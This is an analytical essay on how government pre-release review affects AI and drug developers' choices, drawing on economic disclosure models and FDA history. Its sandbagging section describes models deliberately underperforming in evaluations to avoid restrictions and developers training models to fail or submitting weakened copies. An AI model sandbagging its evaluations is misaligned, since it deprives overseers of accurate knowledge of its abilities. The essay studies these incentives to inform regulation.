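# How government review before release affects what developers build and disclose

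## What pre-release review is and how developers can respond to it

Pre-release review is a government examination of a product before it goes on sale or into public use. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Aircraft designs, pesticides and some exports also go through this kind of review. Many dangerous products are sold without it. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the government crash-tests some of them once they are on the market. Pre-release review of AI models is recent. American and British government bodies have tested some models before release under agreements with their developers, and in 2026 the US government began asking for early access to the most capable ones as a matter of policy.

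Pre-release review can work directly, when an examiner finds a fault and stops the product. It also affects what developers do beforehand, because they know the review is coming and adjust to it. A company may build a safer product or one the examiner has no reason to look at, and it may test more or less than it otherwise would. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that such adjustments are rational for firms under competitive pressure and predicts that they will include moving activity across organizational and national boundaries. The paper offers no data for this argument, and data would be needed to establish how often firms respond in each of these ways and under which rules.

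### The four parts of a review regime

It helps to take a review regime apart, because developers respond to its parts separately.

1. The trigger is the fact that brings a product under review. It can be an event, such as public release or export, or a measurement, such as a test score or the computing power that went into training a model.
2. Somebody has to produce the evidence, which means designing the tests, running them and paying for them.
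3. Somebody decides whether the product may go ahead, and a rule may or may not settle what happens if that person misses a deadline.
4. There is a sanction, or there isn't, for a developer that withholds something.

A government agency can test models without having the power to decide whether they are released. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal that would require a US agency to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them. If the agency ran out of time, the developer could release its model anyway. The Institute concluded that such a requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. A developer with something to hide might be able to avoid scrutiny without lying, just by answering the agency's questions slowly.

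US federal law bars a company from marketing a new drug until the FDA approves it, and a separate check comes before the first human trial. The company designs and pays for the trials, then submits the results to the FDA, whose staff reanalyze them and can inspect the clinics to verify them. Since 1962, the company has had to show that the drug works as well as that it is safe. FDA officials decide whether to approve the drug, and it stays off the market if they miss their target date, so delay hurts the company. The application must report every trial of the drug that the company sponsored, and a company that leaves one out risks prosecution and the loss of its approval. These rules don't cover a trial that nobody ran, unless the FDA asks for it.

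In export licensing, the seller produces the evidence and also makes the first decision, which is whether there is anything to review. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods and technologies, often with numerical limits on performance. Exporters classify their own products against the list, though they may ask the bureau for a ruling. The need for a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If a license is needed, the bureau consults the Defense, State and Energy departments in deciding whether to grant it. Exporters who conceal facts face fines, prison and a ban on exporting. But a product that falls just under a limit may need no license, so its seller may avoid review without concealing anything.

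As of December 2026, governments review AI models before release mostly by agreement with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body since renamed CAISSI, tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under deals reported in May in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier deals. A presidential order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), adds up to 30 days of government access to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and disclaims any mandatory licensing. On paper, the developer still decides, and *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order contains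 no sanction. However, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline. For this reason, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, describes the program as voluntary in name only. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests by agreement, although *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that it would not get the two companies' latest models. China requires a security assessment before many public launches, and the EU requires makers of the largest models to test them and notify the European Commission. A further US accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), covers companies' internal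 controls, audits and board oversight, and so adds no government examination.

### The possible responses

The examples in this table are invented.

| Response | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or weakening a capability | Removes or reduces an ability for every user | A company strips virology papers from its training data |
| Designing to the threshold | Builds the product to fall just outside a rule's limit | A chip maker sets a processor's speed 2% below the level that requires an export license |
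| Staged release | Gives access first to selected users and widens it in steps | Forty banks and power companies get a model a month before the public |
| Jurisdiction shopping | Chooses where to test, launch or locate according to how strict the rules are | A company launches a model in one country and holds it back in a stricter one |
| Internal deployment | Uses a model inside the company without releasing it | Engineers write code with a new model for a year while customers get its predecessor |
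| Underreporting | Leaves known facts out of what it tells a regulator or the public | A report covers nine of ten tests and omits the one in which the model broke into a server |
| Developer sandbagging | Deliberately makes its model look less capable in an evaluation than it is | A company learns which hacking test an agency uses and trains its model to fail it |
| Deliberate ignorance | Skips a test because it would have to report or act on the result | Managers cancel a biology test after lawyers warn that a positive result must go to the government |

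Some responses to review serve its purpose. An official who worries about engineered pathogens should welcome a company's decision to drop virology papers from its training data, and staged release can give defenders time to fix their software before attackers get the same tools. Designing to the threshold is lawful, but whether it does any good depends on how closely the limit tracks the danger. A chip 2% under the limit can do almost everything that a chip just over it can. Underreporting, developer sandbagging and deliberate ignorance are worse for the regulator because they leave the product unchanged and limit what the regulator knows about it.

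A developer's options depend a good deal on what triggers the review. Keeping a model internal avoids a review triggered by public release, but not one triggered by the computing power used in training. Under the June order, the government's 30 days of access end on the date the developer plans to give the model to outside partners. If the developer plans no such release, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days.

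The sanction matters most when a company is choosing between underreporting results and deliberately not looking for them. A penalty for hiding results threatens only companies that have results to hide, so on its own it makes not looking more attractive and may discourage people from writing down what they have seen. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that where no rule requires documentation and outside scrutiny of it, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. It proposes requiring developers to produce those records. That would make it much harder for companies to stay silent, though a company could presumably still comply by running a cursory test.

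### Three explanations of a low score

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking problems in an official evaluation, and a skilled team later gets it to solve 60 by giving it better tools and more attempts. The official score has at least three quite different possible explanations.

The company may have known about the 60, or something near it, and arranged for the 20, which is called developer sandbagging. It might have trained the model to fail that test or sent the agency a weakened copy. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them.

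In model sandbagging, an AI model underperforms on purpose without anyone at the company intending it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of ways models might behave strategically, includes models that do this to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. The warning signs it lists include correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer, uneven results on equally difficult tasks, and worse performance on tests than in real work. A developer could cause this by accident. For example, a model trained to care about its maker's profits might lower its score if it knew that a high score leads to expensive further testing.

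Under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out a model's full ability, can happen without any deliberate attempt to hide that ability. The testers may have had only two days, a small budget, or poor prompts. "Full ability" is also somewhat hard to define, because new techniques keep getting more out of old models. A workable standard is what a well-funded outsider could get the model to do within a fixed period.

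When testers choose not to try very hard, whether this counts as under-elicitation or developer sandbagging depends on what the company believed. If its managers knew the model had the ability, light testing is a form of sandbagging. If they suspected it and preferred not to find out, it is deliberate ignorance. If they were merely rushing to meet a launch date, it is neither. An outsider sees the same score in all three cases, but the difference matters for policy. More time and money for testers will fix a hurried evaluation, while inspections and penalties address deliberately light testing. None of these measures does much about a model that conceals an ability from its own developer.

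### Why AI differs from drugs

Drug approval is an obvious template for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues at length for taking approval regulation of frontier models seriously, and refers to the FDA's experience. The template fits badly in one respect that affects nearly every comparison between the two fields.

A drug maker must prove that its product works. What it tells the regulator about the drug's benefits is also what it wants to tell doctors, and if it runs no trials it gets no approval. Its temptation is to hide harms, such as a side effect that turned up in one trial out of six. (It may well exaggerate the benefits too, but it would do that to everyone.)

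None of the US reviewers requires an AI developer to prove that its model works. Customers judge that themselves. But the capability that a developer sells also triggers review. A model that finds flaws in software is very valuable to a bank that wants to repair its systems, and the same skill can put the model over the threshold in the June order. So the developer benefits if its model looks strong to customers and weak to the regulator. As the order is written, an American developer that reports nothing about its model may still release it, whereas a drug with no data behind it stays off the market.

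The incentive to make a model look weak also applies to the design of the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that firms whose market access or regulation depends on test scores have an incentive to steer the tests toward their own strengths, and that this incentive grows with the stakes and with how easily firms can influence the design. That argument assumes that firms want high scores. Where a high score on a dangerous ability brings scrutiny, firms would, by the same reasoning, have an incentive to steer toward tests that miss the ability.

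Customers limit how far a developer can understate a model's abilities. A company that advertises the best security model on the market can't easily tell the National Security Agency (NSA) that the model is mediocre at security. This check is weaker for abilities that no honest customer wants to buy, such as help with a pathogen, and it disappears when the model never leaves the company. Developers may also have reasons to announce a dangerous strength, and the incentive to look weak will not always outweigh them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's own warning that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Whatever its motive, Anthropic drew scrutiny by disclosing a capability.

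In this respect, AI review is more like export control than drug approval, because the speed that buyers pay for in a chip is also what the control list measures. Using capability to trigger review gives developers a perverse incentive to score poorly. Some AI products do fit the drug model well. *Certified Safe* cites a May 2024 FDA count of more than 800 approved medical devices that use AI. The maker of software that reads X-rays, for example, has to show the FDA that the software does its job or matches a product already on sale, so it has nothing to gain from a poor score.

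### Telling a response to review from other motives

A developer that holds back a model for a month may be responding to a review, but it may also be worried about harm, short of computing power, or waiting for a rival to launch. Companies' explanations are useful but self-interested. Patterns across many products or firms can be more convincing, and researchers look for three.

One sign that developers are designing to a limit is a cluster of products just under it. Suppose a rule covers chips with a speed above 100, and the market has ten chips between 90 and 95, thirty between 95 and 100, and one between 100 and 105. Without the rule, one might expect about ten in each band. Cost and conscience don't explain the extra twenty well, since neither changes abruptly at 100. Buyers might prefer round numbers, so the evidence is strongest if the cluster moves when the government moves the limit.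 Outsiders cannot run this test on the June order because its threshold is secret. But the order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, who might therefore be able to design products to stay just under the threshold.

Another pattern is behavior that changes on the date a rule changes, since safety worries and production costs seldom shift on that exact day. But firms may anticipate a rule, or something else may happen at about the same time, and both problems arise in 2026. Arnold & Porter recount that on May 21 the White House pulled an earlier draft that reportedly would have asked for up to 90 days of access, and that the president signed the 30-day version on June 2. Officials finalized the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many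 Open Questions* in October. It is not obvious which of these dates a researcher should use. The news about Mythos in April also gave developers a reason to be careful and officials a reason to write the order, so caution in June could have come from either the news or the order.

Comparing firms inside a rule with firms outside it removes some of this noise, because a shock like Mythos reaches both groups. The researcher takes the change among covered firms and subtracts the change among the rest:

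effect = (inside, after − inside, before) − (outside, after − outside, before)

If covered firms lengthen the wait between finishing a model and releasing it from 60 days to 90, while other firms go from 60 to 70, the rule's estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 days. This assumes that both groups' waits would have changed by the same amount without the rule. That is less likely to hold for a voluntary program, since the firms that join may be the cautious ones. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warned that major developers could decline to take part. Outsiders also need to know which firms are in each group, but the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies when he discussed the testing program in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Even with a complete list, the sample would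 be very small, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

Occasionally a single case is clear evidence that review changed a release. On June 26, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it was acting at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the company had been planning an open launch. A firm that wants to sell has some reason to blame officials for a delay, but Altman said what OpenAI had planned to do instead, and he said it while the company still needed the government's goodwill. Review very probably changed that release, but this does not show that review explains staged release in general. Arnold & Porter wrote on June 4, before the framework existed, that the models best at exploiting software flaws were already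 available only to a few companies that had agreed to restrict their use. The firm also mentioned reports that the White House had been working with industry to limit access, so developers may not have chosen even those earlier limits entirely on their own.

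## Formal models of when firms reveal, hide or avoid finding out

A company that has tested its product can report the result or keep quiet about it. Economists have built formal models of this choice since about 1980. In the early models, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet under certain conditions, because everyone then assumes the worst about it. Much of the later work is about how those conditions fail. For AI, one of the most important failures is that a developer can avoid the choice by not testing.

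### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose three companies sell similar products, worth 90, 60 and 30 dollars to a buyer depending on how safe they are. Each company knows what its own product is worth. Buyers know only that the three values are equally common, and they pay what they expect a product to be worth. If all three companies keep quiet, buyers pay the average, 60. The company with the best product therefore publishes its test results and charges 90. Buyers can now work out that a silent company's product is worth either 60 or 30, so they offer 45. The middle company then publishes too, because it can charge 60. Only the company with the worst product has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is worth 30.

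Economists call this process unraveling, and it doesn't depend on competition. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that even a monopolist facing rational buyers does best to disclose everything. In one of the paper's examples, a seller of boxed apples may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven.

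Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, stated the idea in a form that covers a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. If reporting costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding information, the regulator should assume that the missing information is very unfavorable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

With dangerous capabilities, the unfavorable result is a high score. A regulator who followed Milgrom's result would treat a developer that submitted no hacking results as if its model were an excellent hacker. A developer with a mediocre model would then want to prove that the model was mediocre, but would struggle to do so. Demonstrating an ability proves that a model has it, but failing a test doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because any model can fail. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a label on a box of apples, unless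 the regulator ran the test or can check how hard the testers tried.

The regulator must also be able to act on suspicion. Buyers punish a firm for withholding information when they pay less for its product, but an agency that cannot stop or delay a release has no comparable penalty.

Grossman also considered qualities that are hard for anyone to check. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers will reasonably distrust a seller who refuses. A developer could similarly promise to compensate victims of break-ins that criminals carry out with its model. But the company can keep that promise only up to the amount it can pay, and the harms that worry officials most could cost more than any company has.

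### When nobody can tell who has tested

Unraveling also requires the audience to know that the firm has the information. Suppose many companies have products like those above, half of them have tested, and buyers can't tell which. Companies that have tested and found their products to be worth 90 or 60 publish the results. The silent companies are those that never tested, whose products are worth 60 on average, and those that tested and got the bad result. Untested companies outnumber those hiding a bad result three to one, so buyers offer any silent company 52.50. A company that knows its product is worth 30 therefore gains 22.50 by staying silent, while each untested company loses 7.50 because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

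Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, derive this result in a general model where each firm decides whether to pay for a test of how harmful its product is. An ignorant firm would like to prove its ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a firm is ignorant. They also assume that the government can sometimes find out what a firm knows, because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. They concede that these two assumptions are in some tension.

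Requiring firms to publish whatever they find prevents them from suppressing bad results, but it can also remove their incentive to test. In the example above, a company that tests under voluntary disclosure will receive 90, 60 or, if it stays silent, 52.50, which averages 67.50. Without a test it receives 52.50, so it would pay up to 15 for one. If companies must publish their results, buyers can infer that a silent company hasn't tested, and they pay it the full 60. A company that does test receives 90, 60 or 30, which also averages 60, so it won't pay anything for a test.

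The effect is weaker in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Testing still has some value to a firm under compulsory disclosure, because knowing its product's risk lets it set a more profitable price. But that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so firms test less. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm under compulsory disclosure captures only half of what the test is worth to society.

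Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had already found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and hidden a bad result. That suspicion restarts the unraveling, which pushes sellers to test and disclose. A disclosure mandate makes silence credible evidence that the seller hasn't tested, so a seller can remain ignorant without buyers assuming the worst.

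Economists have not settled how much the missing tests matter. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. His later paper with Polinsky found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know something about their assets before they investigate. AI developers usually have such knowledge because they watch the model throughout its training.

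The case for voluntary disclosure looks weaker for dangerous capabilities than these general results suggest. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure does better only because more firms test their products, some learn and disclose that their products are fairly safe, and customers who would otherwise have stayed away buy them. Firms still hide bad results, so the extra tests don't help an official who wants to learn about dangerous models, except where developers fix the problems they find without disclosing them.

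Requiring firms to test as well as disclose would be better, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would remove the problem if the government could control testing perfectly. They doubt that regulators know enough to do so, and the testing rules they cite are narrow. US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to flame but not for toxic smoke.

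Letting firms choose their own tests also has a drawback. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) found that sellers who choose what to measure are likely to choose simple pass/fail tests, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark. An official who knew only that a model had passed a hacking test would not know how close it came to the limit.

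Liability can also remove the incentive to hide risks. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, customers stop caring about the risk. The firm then gains nothing by hiding it, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. The firm still has a reason to test, because its price should cover future damages. Like a warranty, liability works only as far as the firm can pay.

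### A developer's choice between testing, reporting and hiding

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine when a regulator is involved. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A test that would settle the question costs $2 million. Reporting a positive result costs $40 million, mostly in sales lost to delay. If the model has the capability and the developer hasn't reported it, there is a 25% chance that somebody exposes it later. The developer then pays a $100 million penalty, whether or not it ran the test.

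Testing and reporting has an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10, while not testing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 = 5, so the developer prefers not to test. If its engineers find the capability by accident, reporting it costs 40, while hiding it has an expected cost of 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the developer hides it. The table gives the expected cost of each plan under these numbers and under three changes to them.

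| | Original numbers | Reporting costs 10 | Penalty is 250 | Penalty is 250, but only for knowing concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Test and report a finding | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Test and hide a finding | 7 | 7 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Cheapest plan | Don't test | Test and report | Test and report | Don't test |
| Choice of a developer that already has a finding | Hide it (25 against 40) | Report it (10 against 25) | Report it (40 against 62.5) | Report it (40 against 62.5) |

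Making reports cheaper and making penalties heavier both work here. (Lower penalties for companies that come forward would work in much the same way as cheaper reports.) To find the break-even points, let p be the chance that the model has the capability, t the cost of the test, R the cost of reporting, q the chance of later exposure and F the penalty. A developer that has found the capability will report it if

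R < qF

A developer that hasn't tested compares t + pR with pqF, and will test and report if

R < qF − t/p

The condition for testing is stricter than the condition for reporting by t/p, which is 10 in this example. With a penalty of 100, a developer will report what it has found only if the cost of reporting is below 25, and will test only if that cost is below 15. If the cost of reporting is 40, the penalty has to exceed 160 for the developer to report and 200 for it to test. At a penalty of 180, therefore, the developer would report any finding it had but would avoid testing so as not to have one. An official who looked only at how companies handle their findings would wrongly conclude that the rule was working.

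As the last column of the table shows, a penalty only for knowing concealment will not get the developer to test, however large it is. The regulator would have to penalize the developer for not testing. In this example, an expected fine of just over 10 would be enough, provided that a token test didn't count.

Testing and reporting costs the developer t + p(R − qF) more than not testing. When reporting costs more than hiding, this difference rises with p, the chance of a dangerous capability. It is 5 when p is 20% and 14 when p is 80%, so the developers with the most reason to suspect their own models gain the most from not testing. When reporting costs less than hiding, the difference falls as p rises, and a strong suspicion becomes a reason to test.

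Testing and hiding the result is never the cheapest plan in the table, because the developer pays for a test that changes nothing. But developers also test to help sell their products. Suppose the same test gives the sales department information worth 3, so that it saves the developer 1 on balance. With the other numbers at their initial values, testing and hiding now costs 4, compared with 5 for not testing and 7 for testing and reporting. This suggests that regulators should worry mostly about underreporting when customers want the capability, as they do with finding software flaws, and mostly about deliberate ignorance when honest customers don't want it.

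In richer models, raising penalties increases disclosure less reliably. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. A fine paid to the government would not have that effect. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news discourages firms from announcing good news, but that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information out. Penalties probably help, but their effect can depend on who receives the money as well as on the amount.

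### What firms submit for approval, and when they stop testing

When products need approval, firms also decide which ones to submit and how much evidence to gather first. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) model a firm that knows more than the regulator about its product's prospects. The firm can run up to two experiments, and the regulator sees the results. At each stage, the firm can submit the product, withdraw it, or run another experiment if one remains. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm.

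To illustrate the model, suppose the regulator wants an expected quality of at least 36%. One firm in five privately rates its product at 33%, and the rest rate theirs at 17%. A successful experiment raises these estimates to 43% and 29%. The regulator would like to approve the better product and reject the weaker one, but it sees the same single success in both cases. In one equilibrium, which exists only if submitting is costly, the better firms submit at once and nearly half of the weaker ones join them. The regulator rejects some submissions at random to discourage the other weaker firms from submitting. The products it approves then have an expected quality of exactly 36%.

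Carpenter and Ting conclude that a regulator can deter firms from submitting their worst products but can't screen out those just below the standard. A high submission cost doesn't solve this. Since a firm wouldn't pay to submit a hopeless product, the regulator finds submissions more credible and approves more of them, including more that it would reject if it knew what the firm knows.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, examine when a company seeking approval stops gathering evidence. In their model, the company pays for research as it goes, and the results gradually raise or lower everyone's estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good. It stops when the estimate is either high enough for approval or so low that more research isn't worth the cost.

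A stricter approval standard makes the company give up sooner. It must gather more evidence and spend more before it can sell anything, so it quits after a run of bad results that it would have tried to reverse under a looser standard. Requiring more proof about promising products therefore reduces research on doubtful ones.

How strict the approval standard is depends on the procedure. Suppose society gains 1 when the regulator approves a good product and loses 3 when it approves a bad one, so approval breaks even when the product has a 75% chance of being good. If the company can apply only once and the regulator must decide immediately, the company stops its research as soon as the estimated chance reaches 75%. If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, it does, because the company pays for the research, and the company gives up earlier on products that are doing badly. A regulator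 that can commit to a standard in advance will often choose one between these two. Henry and Ottaviani show that this commitment leaves both sides better off than open-ended demands do. They associate open-ended demands with the American drug law of 1938 and commitment with the amendments of 1962. When research is expensive enough, though, society does best under the procedure that lets the company decide when to stop.

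This is an argument for telling AI developers the standard in advance, which is difficult when the threshold is classified, as it is in the June order. But a developer that knows the threshold can design to it, so a regulator would have to weigh that risk against the extra testing a clear target might encourage.

Both models of approval assume that a product without approval earns nothing. American developers can sell an AI model without approval, so giving up on research would mean releasing it with less testing. Both models also assume that the evidence is public. Henry and Ottaviani note that private evidence leads to the same outcome if the company can prove what it found and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. For AI, the developer would have to give the regulator a record of how much testing it did, along with the results it chose to submit.

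### Models built for AI

Researchers have begun to model AI regulation directly. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when a regulator that can observe a product's behavior but not its inner workings can drive out every provider that breaks a rule while keeping every provider that complies. The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers licenses that tie the price a provider may charge to its test results. It tries to set the terms so that a provider expects to recover the fee only if it complies.

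They prove that suitable terms exist only if any random mixture of products that break the rule also breaks it. (A further technical condition is that the set of rule-breaking results includes its own boundary.) Ordinary checklists can fail this requirement. Suppose a rule bars any chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines in more than 20% of test conversations, or about weapons in more than 20%. One model gives dangerous advice in 30% of conversations about medicines and in none about weapons, and another does the reverse. A company that randomly assigns each conversation to one of the two with equal probability scores 15% on both counts and passes, though it has improved neither model. The regulator can close this gap by banning the mixtures, but this also excludes some providers that do comply.

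The theorem assumes that providers know how their products behave, and that products behave the same way in testing as in real use. It is therefore of little use for analyzing deliberate ignorance or a developer that sends the regulator a weakened copy.

The examiner has incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators that the government licenses to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good evaluations, and one that doesn't invest catches no unsafe companies. The companies see what the regulator has chosen and then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

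If a government pays these regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch, they might not recover what they spend on evaluation, because good evaluation can frighten companies into behaving well and leave nobody to catch. The regulators then stop investing, and companies notice. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators in every case except when they miss unsafe behavior that they should have found. To do this, the government needs some way to discover dangerous conduct after the regulators have passed it. The same reasoning suggests not judging a government testing body by how many dangerous models it catches, because its work may be making developers behave better.

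The effect of a rule also depends on which company it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises with the safety of the final product. For illustration, if they have equal costs and split the revenue evenly in that version, the developer raises safety to 0.5 and the specialist raises it to 1.0. If the government then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.8, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.8 unaided. This raises the developer's profit from 0.75 to 0.80 but lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.8. Requiring the developer to reach 0.5 as well would restore safety to 1.0.

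Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists alone can backfire in this way under a wide range of conditions, and that suitable minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off. Their model shows that a rule can reduce safety even when everybody obeys it, but because it assumes compliance, it doesn't cover what companies would hide.

Staged release may not need a regulator. In Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues' (2026) *The Oracle's Gambit*, a laboratory decides when to give a new model to people defending software and when to give it to everyone, including attackers. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving the same model to both sides at once therefore doesn't help defenders and can hurt them. Giving defenders early access works better than releasing the model publicly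 right away or withholding it from everyone.

The laboratory in this model chooses early access without government involvement, but the model assumes that the laboratory weighs the defenders' welfare against the cost of delay. A laboratory that cared only about the cost of delay would have no reason to wait. The estimates of what AI adds to each side's abilities are also uncertain, because they came from a panel of language models instead of human experts.

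None of these models can establish which side of the break-even point a real developer is on. In the reporting example, a developer that avoids testing when the chance of exposure is 25% will test and report when it is 60%. The actual chance could be high for a model that millions of people use and low for one that never leaves the company. The cost of delay could vary just as much, since a month might matter little to a market leader and a great deal to a company whose rival is about to launch. Research on actual firms can narrow these figures somewhat, but the chance of exposure is likely to remain the hardest to estimate because researchers can't count the cases that companies hid successfully.

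## Statistical studies of what drug and device makers choose to develop

Review can change what a company builds long before it has results to report or hide. Most of the statistical evidence for this effect comes from American drugs and medical devices, which companies have had to submit to the FDA for decades. Researchers can count the products that reached human trials or the market, but they rarely see the ideas that companies dropped earlier. They have to infer what is missing by comparing development under a rule with development before the rule, in another country, or of similar products that the rule treats differently.

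### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked also removed a 180-day limit on FDA reviews and let the agency regulate clinical testing. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new drugs before and after the change. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year based on a chemical nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. New combinations and copies of existing drugs fell more steeply, from 298 a year to 94.

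Peltzman then estimated how many new chemicals companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year, companies close a fixed share of the gap between that number and the drugs they already have. In the data for 1948 to 1962, the share is about two-thirds, so if companies wanted 600 drugs and had 540, they would add about 40 that year. The model predicts 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law.

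Peltzman's conclusion is a strong one to draw from only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and his conclusion depends on the model's prediction that it would have recovered without the law. Critics have proposed other causes for the decline. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, or thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, may have made doctors and companies wary of new drugs.

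British figures allow a partial check, since both of those causes should have affected Britain too. Thalidomide had been sold there, whereas the FDA had kept it off the American market. In 1960 and 1961, companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain. From 1966 to 1971, they introduced only 0.52 times as many. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the law's effect, because most of the British drugs came from firms that also sold in the United States and might abandon a drug that wasn't profitable in both markets. However, the baseline covers only two years, and some drugs missing from the American market may have been developed but launched in Britain first.

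Companies also seem to have shifted toward more widely prescribed categories of medicine. The average category that gained an important new drug accounted for 1.8% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5% afterwards. This is probably because a company has to pay for much the same trials whether a drug will have many buyers or few, so a more expensive application favors drugs for common conditions.

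To judge whether the missing drugs would have been worth having, Peltzman looked at how demand for new drugs changed as doctors and patients gained experience with them. He concluded that consumers lost far more in useful drugs than they saved on useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. That figure leaves out any gain in safety, even though thalidomide had made people worry about safety.

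### Cancer research and the wait for results

A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that the drug extends patients' lives, which takes longer when the patients would have lived a long time anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of two prostate cancer trials. A company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early-stage cancer.

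Patents make the longer trial a particularly bad investment. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies nearly always file before trials begin. A company that filed on the day each of these trials started would have had 17 years of protected sales from the first drug and two from the second. Since 1984, US law has let companies recover some of the patent time they lose to trials, up to five years. Companies may also be too impatient to wait for distant profits. The study doesn't establish whether patents or impatience matters more.

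Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by cancer type and how far the cancer had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 6,000 enrolled patients with localized tumors, and about 500 tested ways to prevent cancer.

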